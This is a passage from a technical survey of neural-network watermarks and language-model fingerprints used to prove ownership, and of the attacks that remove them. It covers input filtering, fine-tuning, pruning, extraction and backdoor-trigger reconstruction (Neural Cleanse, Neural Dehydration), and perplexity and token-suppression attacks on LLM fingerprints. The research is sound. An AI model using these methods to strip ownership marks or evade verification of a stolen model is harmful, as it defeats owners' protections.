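Here cₙ is a code that a hash function calculates from image n, Key identifies the owner, and ‖ joins two strings. The function h scrambles a string in a practically irreversible way, and L turns a string into a class label. Each label depends on the key and on all the images up to that point, so someone falsely claiming ownership cannot simply pick labels that suit another person's model. The owner also records the key and a combined hash of the images on a time-stamped ledger.

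With 100 trigger samples, the CIFAR-10 network had a task accuracy of 92.5%, about the same as with four other kinds of trigger. The filter could not separate the trigger samples from ordinary images, however many examples the attacker had. But the filter examined only the image, and the results for exponential weighting suggest that a detector that also considers the network's answer would do better.

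Triggers made from ordinary images are also vulnerable to voting among several networks. Hitaj and Mancini combined seven MNIST networks, each with its own watermark of ten abstract pictures, and returned the most common answer. On average, an owner could verify at most 25.5% of the target labels, or 34% with three networks. Two or three matches out of ten are weak evidence, but the same rates over 100 samples would exceed a threshold of 20%. The other networks label an abstract picture more or less at random, so their votes are split. Given a photograph of a frog, most of them would answer "frog" and outvote the target label almost every time.

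### Does visual similarity hide a trigger?

Designers often judge covertness, or how hard it is to tell trigger samples from ordinary inputs, by comparing a trigger sample with the original image. Three measures are common:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels on a 256-level scale. Higher values mean smaller differences.
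- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and is 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images, and is 0 for identical images.

Yang and colleagues report all three, along with the share of trigger samples that two general anomaly detectors flagged. Local Outlier Factor looks for inputs in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and Isolation Forest looks for inputs that a few random splits separate from the rest. On CIFAR-10 they found:

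| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Flagged by Local Outlier Factor | Flagged by Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 10.9 | 0.02 | 0.614 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 23.7 | 0.61 | 0.440 | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Content | 26.5 | 0.99 | 0.042 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| BlindMark | 36.7 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0% | 0% |
| Compression (ComMark) | 42.9 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| Margin-based | infinite | 1 | 0 | 9.8% | 13.4% |
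| Ordinary images, for comparison | – | – | – | 10.2% | 13.4% |

A PSNR of 42.9 means a typical change of less than 2 grey levels per pixel, which a person would hardly notice. But the detectors also passed every abstract picture and flagged at least a tenth of the ordinary photographs, so a result of 0% from them is weak evidence that a trigger is covert. Neither detector had examples of the trigger to learn from, whereas the filter in a capsulation attack does.

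The opposite mismatch, where a detector finds patterns that people cannot see, is more dangerous for owners. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) converted images to frequencies with the transform that JPEG uses. All the backdoor triggers they examined added content at high frequencies, where natural images have little. They trained a detector on ordinary images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures, but not on any of the triggers used in the test. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.99% of images with one nearly invisible trigger and, going by the paper's figures, flagged about 2% of clean images. A detector trained on pixels caught only 56% of those trigger images. Across all triggers and datasets, the frequency detector averaged 98.5%.

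PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS miss such traces because they summarise the overall difference between two images. The operator does not have the original image for comparison, and only needs some feature that is rare among ordinary queries to recognise the owner's.

### Fingerprints in language models

Owners can mark a language model in a similar way, by training it to give a particular response to a secret query. Researchers usually call this a fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten such schemes. They assume that whoever runs the stolen model has its weights and knows the fingerprinting method, but doesn't know the secret queries and cannot run another model of the same quality to rewrite the answers.

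Some fingerprints are easy to screen out by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the schemes find their queries by automatic optimisation, which produces jumbles of fragments from several languages and scripts. Nasery and colleagues used a small language model to refuse any query whose perplexity was much higher than that of real chatbot conversations. This stopped all the fingerprints of these three schemes with almost no loss of usefulness. *KinGuard* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 11,249 for ProFLingo, one of the three optimised schemes; 86 for Chain&Hash, which asks unusual questions in normal language; and 15 for its own narrative texts.

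Natural queries pass this filter, so the operator has to interfere with the answer instead. A model that has memorised a response gives it an unusually high probability. Nasery and colleagues blocked the most likely tokens near the start of an answer whenever their probability was suspiciously high. A stronger version also blocked similar spellings. Against five schemes that rely on memorised responses, these attacks suppressed 90% to 100% of the fingerprints and reduced benchmark performance by about 10% or less.

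Two schemes held up better. EditMF teaches the model the name of the protagonist in a novel that does not exist. When the owner asked for the name in four different wordings and one correct answer was enough, about 30% of the fingerprints survived on a Llama model, but only about 5% on a Qwen model. The other scheme, a domain-specific watermark, makes the model slightly favour a secret set of tokens when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health, rather than give a fixed response. The operator can estimate these tokens by comparing the model's probabilities with another model's, and then suppress them. This hid the watermark in 65% of answers and lowered benchmark performance by 8%.

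The remaining 35% still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass only 1% of the time. Over 100 independent queries, that would be very strong evidence of copying. Nasery and colleagues also note that an owner can combine several queries, but warn that the operator might then notice the subject and block it.

An attacker with several stolen models can combine them, as Hitaj and Mancini did with image classifiers. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ran three language models together. In one attack, each model lists its 20 most likely next tokens, and the service generally keeps only those that appear on at least two lists. This suppressed every fingerprint in three schemes, because the other models were unlikely to list the secret response. In a second attack, each model votes for whichever of the others'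 complete answers has the lowest perplexity. This suppressed 98% and 100% of the fingerprints in two schemes, but only 78% in ImF, whose responses read more naturally. On one of the six models tested, half of the ImF fingerprints survived.

The domain-specific approach that best resisted Nasery and colleagues' attacks can make the model write much worse. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, reproduced a version that marks answers in French. Accuracy on French benchmarks fell only from 64% to 61%, but perplexity in open-ended writing rose from 4.6 to 28.3. They propose favouring a secret token only when it is already almost as likely as the model's top choice, and combining the weaker evidence from many answers. This improved the balance between text quality and detection when they changed the sampling settings, compressed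 the model or fine-tuned it. They did not test it against an operator who deliberately suppresses the signal.

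## When do fine-tuning, pruning or copying erase a watermark?

Altering or screening queries hides a watermark but leaves it in the stolen network. Fine-tuning, pruning or storing the weights less precisely might remove it permanently, and a new network trained on the stolen network's outputs may never acquire it.

### Fine-tuning as forgetting

The owner embedded the watermark with two training terms, one for the task and one for the trigger samples. The attacker's images contain no triggers, so only the task term remains. Each step of fine-tuning calculates the gradient of this term, which is the direction in which the penalty for wrong answers rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

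new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ; D_clean)

Here η is the learning rate and D_clean the attacker's data. To a first approximation, the step changes the penalty on the trigger samples by

−η ∇L(θ; D_trigger) · ∇L(θ; D_clean)

A fine-tuning step therefore harms the watermark whenever the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, and nothing in the attacker's data prevents this. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns a second, dissimilar task and loses its ability to perform the first.

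A network tends to forget its watermark slowly at first. When embedding ends, the penalty on the trigger samples is close to its minimum, so its gradient is nearly zero. The penalty then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so a small shift can leave every target label intact.

### Learning rate, data and layers

How far the weights can move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, express this as a bound:

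distance moved ≤ G × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

G is the largest gradient and T is the number of steps. They prove that their watermark survives if the distance stays below Δ/(2L), where Δ is the gap between the detection scores of marked and unmarked models and L is the most that a score can change per unit of distance. L is very hard to determine for a large network, so the result explains why gentle fine-tuning fails to erase the watermark but doesn't establish how much fine-tuning the watermark can withstand.

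Many early studies tested watermarks against gentle fine-tuning. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that one well-known scheme was tested at learning rates of only 0.001 and 0.0001. Their own test ran for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, starting at a rate of 0.05 and halving it every five epochs. Summed over all epochs, these rates come to 0.49, about 16 times the total for 30 epochs at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, this fine-tuning reduced the watermark success rate from nearly 100% to 57% for a text trigger, 28% for noise and 19% for unrelated images. Task accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

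Whether fine-tuning erases a watermark also depends on the attacker's data. With few images, the network soon fits them all, the gradient shrinks and the weights stop changing. Gan and colleagues gave their attacker 10,000 images that the owner had not trained on.

An attacker who updates only the last layer barely tests a watermark. In ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer contains 5,130 of roughly 11 million weights. It multiplies 512 features, calculated by the earlier layers, by one weight per class. The gradient for the weight that connects feature j to class c is

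(p_c − y_c) × h_j

where p_c is the predicted probability of the class, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and h_j is the strength of the feature. If ordinary images hardly activate a feature, its weights hardly change. The earlier layers do not change at all, so they still produce the same features for a trigger sample.

Networks do seem to use largely separate features for triggers and ordinary inputs. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits and to respond to a small white square in the corner. The square activated different neurons from the digits, and fewer of them.

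The owner's choice of labels also affects forgetting. Ngo and colleagues tested five embedding methods with four kinds of trigger. In most cases, more of the watermark survived when all trigger samples had the same target label. They suggest this is because using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples per label. But matches on a single repeated label are weaker evidence of copying.

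### Evolved triggers

Fine-tuning can weaken one version of a trigger far more than another. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 test images and randomly altered copies of them. The success rate of their older Key trigger, which slightly changes pixels at random positions, fell by 74 percentage points, while that of an optimised version fell by only 0.3 points.

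They chose the new positions by differential evolution, a search that keeps a set of candidate patterns and combines three at a time:

new pattern = P₀ + F × (P₁ − P₂)

The search replaced an old pattern with a new one if an unmarked network correctly classified more of the images carrying the new pattern. This was meant to reduce false triggering, and it did so by up to a factor of ten. The selected pixels moved towards the edges of the image, away from the object.

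Better positions probably explain only part of the gain in robustness. Guo and Potkonjak made their older trigger too faint to see, whereas the optimised one changes 64 pixels by 100 of the 256 levels, and they report that larger changes make a watermark more robust. A visible logo lost about 1 point whether or not they had optimised it. An attack with 1,000 images is also fairly light, and a trigger near the edges is vulnerable to cropping.

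### Unmarked networks close to the marked one

Gan and colleagues explored which networks lie near a marked one. They measured distance relative to the overall size of the weights:

relative distance = ‖θ − θ_w‖ / ‖θ_w‖

where θ_w stands for the marked network's weights. Forty steps of fine-tuning moved the network by 0.14, which was enough to make the success rate low while task accuracy stayed high. When they moved the weights in the direction that most increases the penalty on the trigger samples, a distance of 0.03 brought the success rate close to zero. An attacker cannot calculate this direction without the trigger samples, but might reach one of these networks by another route.

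Their defence trains the network to keep its watermark throughout this neighbourhood:

minimise over θ: L(θ; D_task) + α × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖ of L(θ + δ; D_trigger)

At each step, the owner shifts the weights by a relative distance ε (0.02 on CIFAR-10) in the direction that most harms the watermark. The owner then calculates which change would restore the target labels at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights together with the normal task update. Margin-based watermarking does the same but shifts the image instead of the weights.

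The first version of Gan and colleagues' method made watermarks less robust. Across six removal attacks, the text trigger's success rate fell by an average of 82 percentage points, compared with 59 after standard training. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch of images. These values differ between trigger samples and ordinary images, and the attacker fine-tunes with ordinary images. When Gan and colleagues normalised trigger samples with the values from ordinary images, the average drop was 10 points.

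The table gives success rates after fine-tuning and after fine-pruning, which deletes neurons before fine-tuning. The ImageNet networks distinguish 100 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Standard training: fine-tuned | Standard training: fine-pruned | Worst-case training: fine-tuned | Worst-case training: fine-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, text | 57% | 75% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 28% | 28% | 67% | 76% |
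| CIFAR-10, unrelated images | 19% | 25% | 96% | 95% |
| ImageNet, text | 22% | 9% | 58% | 21% |
| ImageNet, noise | 10% | 3% | 34% | 12% |
| ImageNet, unrelated images | 47% | 37% | 94% | 82% |

The defence lowered task accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by between 1 and 3 points on ImageNet. It helped unrelated-image triggers most on both datasets. Noise remained the weakest trigger, and an attack that first reconstructs the trigger still cut the noise trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3%.

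Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes an attacker who moves the weights no more than a certain distance. A real attacker can move them any distance, as long as the network remains accurate.

### Pruning and lower precision

The simplest form of pruning zeroes the weights closest to zero. These weights contribute little to any answer, including the secret ones. If the weights follow a bell curve, the half closest to zero accounts for only about 7% of the sum of their squares.

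Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If a 4-bit format spaces its 16 values evenly across four standard deviations on either side of zero, rounding moves the weights by a relative distance of about 0.15, slightly more than the 0.14 that fine-tuning needed to suppress a watermark. But rounding errors are close to random, and a random shift in a space of 11 million dimensions typically has only about 1/3,300 of its length in the direction that harms the watermark most.

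Experiments with random noise fit this explanation, since training a network to withstand random weight changes evidently does not protect its watermark from fine-tuning. Gan and colleagues also tested an earlier defence, certified watermarking, which adds random noise to the weights during embedding. On CIFAR-10, these watermarks lost more across the six attacks than watermarks from standard training, for all three triggers.

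Pruning is a greater threat to a watermark when the attacker selects neurons by their behaviour. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that ordinary images activate least, which should include those that respond mainly to the trigger. Gan and colleagues deleted 90% of the neurons in the last layer before the classifier and then fine-tuned as before. On CIFAR-10, this was no more effective than fine-tuning alone, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it lowered every success rate further. On CIFAR-100, the text trigger's success rate fell to 2%, compared with 20% after fine-tuning alone.

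### Bringing a forgotten watermark back

Fine-tuning can suppress a watermark without completely erasing it. Ngo and colleagues took networks that no longer produced the target labels and trained them for another 30 epochs on the owner's original training data, without any trigger samples. The success rate recovered in some cases, to as much as 100%. Their explanation is that the original training had settled in a region of low penalty, and that training on the original data again moves weights still on the slopes of this region back down.

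How well a watermark recovered depended on its trigger and on how much the attacker had changed the weights. After fine-tuning at the lowest of three learning rates, watermarks that used noise, unrelated images or adversarial images (photographs altered to fool a classifier) all recovered to some extent. Those using unrelated images recovered most clearly, even after fine-tuning at higher rates, although their success rate then varied between high and low. Watermarks that used text recovered least and sometimes deteriorated further, perhaps because the rest of the image looks like ordinary training data.

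To use this as evidence, the owner would have to retrain someone else's model. Ngo and colleagues suggest doing so through a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or asking a neutral party to do it. They reason that only a marked network can regain a high success rate. But an owner who checks after every epoch and reports the best result has 30 chances of a false match, so the threshold would have to be based on results from unmarked networks retrained in the same way.

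An authorised customer can also slow the forgetting of the watermark by mixing the original data into their fine-tuning. This slowed forgetting in ResNet-18 with noise and unrelated images, but not in a small vision transformer, whose watermark sometimes disappeared even faster.

### Why copies usually lose the watermark

In model extraction, the attacker chooses a new network's weights to

minimise over θ_copy: average over queries x of ℓ(f_copy(x), f_owner(x))

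where f_owner and f_copy are the two networks' answers and ℓ penalises differences between them. What the owner's network does elsewhere has no direct influence on the copy.

Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also trains it to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs normally. With R(x) standing for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise, the network answers 1 when this score is positive:

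owner's score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should. If x₂ is −1, it equals x₁, so the answer is 1 for any positive x₁. The attacker queries only ordinary inputs and obtains

copy's score = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

On ordinary inputs the two networks almost always agree. But when x₂ is −1, the copy's score is at most −0.04, so it answers 0 and the watermark is lost. The third term of the owner's score serves both the task and the watermark, but sharing a neuron does not preserve the watermark in a copy if the queries never show how that neuron affects the response to the trigger.

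### Tying the trigger to the task

Jia and colleagues' remedy, entangled watermarks, makes the network represent trigger samples and ordinary images in the same way. The owner selects images from one class, adds a trigger and gives them the label of a different class. The training then mixes their internal representations with those of real images from the target class. It uses the soft nearest neighbour loss:

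loss = −average over i of log(Sᵢ / Aᵢ)

Sᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) over all other points j in the same group as point i, and Aᵢ is the same sum over all other points in both groups. The two groups are the trigger samples and the real images, and T determines how much distant points count. The loss is low when the groups form separate clusters and high when they overlap. The owner trains the network to increase the loss, so that a copy that learns to recognise the target class should also learn part of the trigger response.

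On average, the copies returned the target label for more than 38% of the trigger samples, compared with less than 10% for a standard watermark. The owner's network lost an average of 0.81 points of task accuracy. Jia and colleagues say that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. That standard is lenient for an accusation of theft because it allows one false claim in 20.

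Ngo and colleagues later made copies of several marked CIFAR-10 networks. Their attacker used the owner's own training images as queries, saw only the predicted labels, and trained a copy with the same architecture. The last two columns are for the vision transformer, and "worst-case" refers to the training method by Gan and colleagues:

| Success rate in the copy | Standard, ResNet-18 | Entangled, ResNet-18 | Worst-case, ResNet-18 | Standard, transformer | Worst-case, transformer |
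|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0% | 65.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 47% |
| Text | 1.5% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 4% | 7.5% |
| Unrelated images | 18% | 69% | 40.5% | 27.5% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial images | 19.5% | 65% | 12.5% | 26.5% | 73.5% |

Entanglement helped with every trigger, but not enough to preserve the text watermark. The transformer results are surprisingly good for a method that Gan and colleagues designed to withstand changes to the weights, but they come from a small transformer with a task accuracy of only 76% to 79% and may not apply to large pretrained ones. Retraining on the original data did not strengthen the watermark in any copy, presumably because a copy starts from different weights and ends up in a different region of weight space.

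MEA-Defender makes its trigger images by joining images from two classes, such as airplanes and cars, which links the trigger to the task through both the input and the output. Lv and colleagues reason that an attacker has to query images of airplanes and cars to copy the task, and that these contain all the visual features of the joined images. The network's outputs for joined images also resemble those for ordinary airplanes and cars, so a copy that reproduces the ordinary outputs should also reproduce the outputs for joined images.

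The watermark's success rate in the copies averaged 83% across four extraction attacks and five datasets, above the 30% threshold. It averaged 64% when the copy had a different architecture. The rate was 81% after the copies were fine-tuned and 70% after they were pruned.

Lv and colleagues also found that entangled watermarks had a success rate of only 3% in copies with a different architecture. Jia and colleagues had assumed that the attacker uses the same architecture, and so had Ngo and colleagues. An attacker can easily choose another one, so the higher figures for entangled watermarks overstate the protection.

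### What the tie costs

A watermark that passes to copies more reliably may damage the owner's network. Zhu, Liang and colleagues showed this in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) with a deliberately crude watermark. They relabelled ordinary images of one class as another and trained the network on them very often. On CIFAR-100, this watermark passed to copies better than any other they tested. In the extreme case, the network misclassifies the whole relabelled class, but overall accuracy falls by only about 1 point because there are 99 other classes. They call this the robustness pitfall.

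Two more sophisticated watermarks, MEA-Defender and the margin-based watermark, also survive copying partly because the copies learn from the original network's mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the networks with these watermarks misclassified 5% and 12% of their own training images, respectively, and Zhu and colleagues used the training images as queries to make the copies. Without the misclassified images, the watermark's success rate in the copies dropped from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender and from 79% to 53% for the margin-based watermark. An attacker who knows the correct labels could also leave out those images.

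The watermarks also made the networks easier to fool. Zhu and colleagues searched for a single change to at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, that makes a network misclassify as many images as possible. They ran the test on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Watermark | Task accuracy | Images misclassified after the pixel change | Success rate after fine-pruning | Success rate in a copy |
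|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Random noise on the weights | 97.2% | 71.0% | 60% | 6% |
| Entangled | 95.9% | 83.2% | 35% | 16% |
| Margin-based | 89.8% | 12.3% | 53% | 33% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 97% | 49% |
| Correctly labelled hard images | 98.0% | 2.5% | 92% | 68% |

For a face-recognition or security system, this vulnerability could matter more than the lost accuracy. The accuracy figures vary between studies. Yang and colleagues measured a loss of at most 2.1 points for MEA-Defender and margin-based watermarks on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhu and colleagues' networks had a task accuracy of about 85%, compared with 93% for entangled watermarks. How intensively each group trained on the trigger samples may explain the difference.

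The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' own method, which uses no wrong labels. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to produce images that clearly belong to a class but that ordinary classifiers misclassify. The owner then trains the network to classify them correctly. Since a good unmarked network might also classify some of them correctly, the success rate is the accuracy on these images minus the accuracy on similar images that the marked network still gets wrong. Unmarked networks scored between −1% and 0.2%.

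To help the watermark pass to copies, the method also makes the network easier to imitate, for example by training it to give similar answers when random patches cover parts of an image. Fine-tuning on images altered to fool the network still reduced the watermark's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 56%, compared with 25% for the margin-based watermark and 32% for MEA-Defender.

### Robot-control models

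Sun and colleagues' GuardVLA watermarks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A deliberately wrong answer is unacceptable when it moves a robot arm, so they hide a six-bit message in the training images and teach the model to make the correct movements for them. The trace this training leaves in the model is the watermark.

To find the watermark, the owner replaces two parts of the suspect model. A specially trained projector replaces the part that passes visual information to the language model, and a classifier replaces the part that outputs movements. The classifier estimates the probability that the model carries the watermark. Whoever runs the suspect model has to allow these replacements, so the owner cannot check for the watermark with ordinary queries alone.

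The average probability stayed close to 100% when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on a different set of robot tasks. They then tried three ways of removing the watermark from OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open model:

| Attack | Robot tasks completed | Average watermark probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 86.4% | 100% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 100% |
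| Adaptive fine-tuning | 86.6% | 100% |

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is normally a form of extraction. But here the student started as an identical copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps at a low learning rate. The result shows that the watermark survives a little more training, but not that a newly trained copy would inherit it.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker had the owner's secret projector and classifier, which a real thief would be unlikely to have, and trained the model to lower the classifier's score. But the training loss gave removal only a hundredth of the weight of the robot tasks, and the attack ran for at most 1,500 steps. Giving removal more weight might have erased the watermark, or it might have left the robot unable to do its tasks before the watermark was gone.

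## Can an attacker reconstruct a trigger that was never disclosed?

Fine-tuning a stolen network on ordinary images may not remove the secret answers. An attacker who knew the trigger could train the network to ignore it, often in a single pass through a few thousand images. The owner keeps the trigger secret, but the network has learned to recognise it, so the weights hold information about what it looks like. Most methods for extracting that information were first developed to protect people who download networks that might contain a backdoor. A watermark is technically a backdoor, so a thief can use the same methods against the owner.

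### Searching for the smallest change

Getting a network to classify any photograph as an "airplane" normally takes a large change to the image. If the network has a trigger for "airplane", a small patch is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference by searching, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the network give nearly all images that label.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image x:

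x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a label y, the search is then

minimise over m and Δ: average over images x of ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is the penalty for any answer other than y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that change. The first term is lower for candidates that produce the label y, and the second is lower for smaller candidates. Bolun Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the candidate keeps producing y on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the candidate and keeps the network's weights fixed.

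This produces one candidate per label, including labels that have no trigger. To find the real one, they compare sizes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the candidate sizes from their median. An unusually small candidate with an index above 2 counts as a trigger. The index was above 3 for all six networks with a backdoor and below 2 for their clean counterparts. Searching all 1,283 labels of a face-recognition network took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Dropping unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

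To remove the backdoor, they took 10% of the training images, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the true labels, and trained the network for one epoch. (For the smallest dataset they used all the training images.) The table shows how many images with the original trigger still received the target label:

| Network | Before | After training on ordinary images only | After training with the reconstructed trigger | After training with the original trigger |
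|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 1.4% |

Task accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The reconstructed trigger worked almost as well as the original. However, all four triggers were white squares in the bottom right corner covering about 1% of the image, which is close to the ideal case for this search.

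### Why an approximate trigger is enough

None of the reconstructions was an exact copy. In the network for 65 faces, the original square covered 576 pixels, and the reconstructed mask added up to only 171. Bolun Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the search removes any pixel that is not needed.

A network generalises from the trigger samples it was trained on, as it does from other training images. If a white square produces the target label, a smaller or slightly tinted square probably does too. Qiu and colleagues call these similar triggers approximate keys. Training the network to ignore an approximate key also disables the original trigger when both act through the same neurons. In the traffic-sign network, the 1% of neurons that responded most to the trigger had an average activation of 43 for ordinary images,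 270 for images with the reconstructed trigger and 304 for images with the original.

Removal can fail when the reconstructed trigger acts through different neurons from the original. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that a mismatched trigger makes removal much less effective. One network in the Neural Cleanse tests had a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. The reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a tenth of the original's size. Deleting the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstruction cut its success rate to 10%, but the original trigger still worked on 87% of images. Retraining with the reconstruction lowered the original trigger's success rate to 4%. Retraining on ordinary images alone lowered it to 11%, so the reconstruction added little.

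The search can also find a pattern that nobody planted. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined a normally trained ImageNet network and found that changing about 205 pixels in a 224×224 image made it classify most turtles as birds. The patterns they reconstructed from networks with planted backdoors were about as small. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can return a pattern for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" that resembles an actual airplane. An attacker who trains the network to ignore such a pattern may leave the watermark intact.

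### Triggers that are not a small patch

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern with one target label. Many watermarks do not fit this description. The Noise design covers the whole image, and the Abstract design uses unrelated pictures with different labels. Later methods relax the assumption.

MOTH, a method by Tao and colleagues, looks for the smallest trigger between each pair of classes in both directions, for example from turtle to bird and from bird to turtle. It then trains the network to keep the true label when either trigger is present. This removes both natural and planted shortcuts, so the attacker doesn't need to work out which one belongs to the owner. A network with n classes has n(n − 1) such directions, so a scheduler picks the pairs whose separation can still increase the most. With 5% of the training data, MOTH reduced the success rate of planted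 backdoors from almost 100% to 1% on average.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, search for the trigger among the network's internal features. A trigger that warps or recolours the whole image has no fixed pattern of pixels, but it should still push some group of features to nearly the same values whatever the image shows. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a second network to alter images while searching for such a group. The altered images must stay similar to the originals, and setting the selected features to their average values must produce the target label. The attacker then reverses the sign of those features inside the stolen network. With ten clean images per class, this lowered the average success rate of seven kinds of backdoor to 0.26%.

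### Neural Dehydration

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, developed an attack specifically for watermarks. They reconstruct whole images instead of a pattern to paste onto one. For each class c, they start with a batch B of 250 random images and

minimise over B: sum over images x in B of ℓ(f(x), c) + R(B)

The term R penalises large pixel values, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and any departure from the statistics that batch normalisation stored in the network during training:

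sum over layers of ‖μ(B) − μ‖² + ‖σ²(B) − σ²‖²

Here μ and σ² are the stored means and variances, and μ(B) and σ²(B) are those of the reconstructed images. Owners show the network the trigger samples far more often than any ordinary image, which leaves traces in the stored values. The reconstructed images contained white patches when the owner had used an entangled watermark with a white square, and colourful fringes when the triggers were abstract pictures.

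The reconstructed images also contain much of what the network knows about the class, so unlearning all of them would damage task accuracy. Lu and colleagues reduce the damage in two steps:

1. They estimate whether all trigger samples share one target label. In that case the network should be unusually resistant to noise on images of that class, and they keep only the images reconstructed for it.
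2. They rank the reconstructed images by how strongly they activate the neurons typical of the class. The less typical half stands in for the trigger samples, and the network learns to give these images a different label. If there is a single target label, the other half keeps its label and helps preserve task accuracy.

With 1,000 labelled images, or 2% of the training set, the attack brought all ten watermarks on CIFAR-10 below their decision thresholds. Lu and colleagues report rescaled scores, which correspond to success rates of about 3% for the Content design, 7% for exponential weighting and 13% for Abstract. When they replaced their own reconstruction method with Neural Cleanse, only one of the three watermarks they tried, Content, fell below its threshold. Their own attack could also remove the five watermarks with a single target label without using any data, and this reduced task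 accuracy by at most 5.5 points.

On CIFAR-100, seven of the ten watermarks stayed above their thresholds after an attack with the same number of images, so the claim that the attack erases all ten does not extend to that dataset. Abstract kept a success rate of about 22%, against a threshold of 1.8%. Even on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered task accuracy by 7.9 points for Abstract and by 5.5 points for an older design by Guo and Potkonjak that sets certain pixels according to the owner's signature. Both count as removed because Lu and colleagues require the model to keep only 90% of its original accuracy, but neither would count under the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues used.

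An owner can also use decoys to disrupt the first step of the attack. When Lu and colleagues added 200 decoy trigger samples with one shared label to a watermark with many labels, the attack concentrated on the wrong class and left the watermark almost intact. The decoys lowered task accuracy by about 3 points, and an attacker who suspects them can unlearn the images from every class.

### How SEW narrows the trigger

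All these attacks depend on finding something close to the trigger. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) proposes that this search works better when the trigger tolerates more noise, because a gradient can then guide the search from further away. Qiu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Neural Dehydration, used the same idea to build a watermark called Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking (SEW).

To find the noise upper bound, their measure of trigger tolerance, they start from σ = 0, repeatedly add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trigger samples, and update σ:

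new σ = σ + η × average of (p_target − p_rival)

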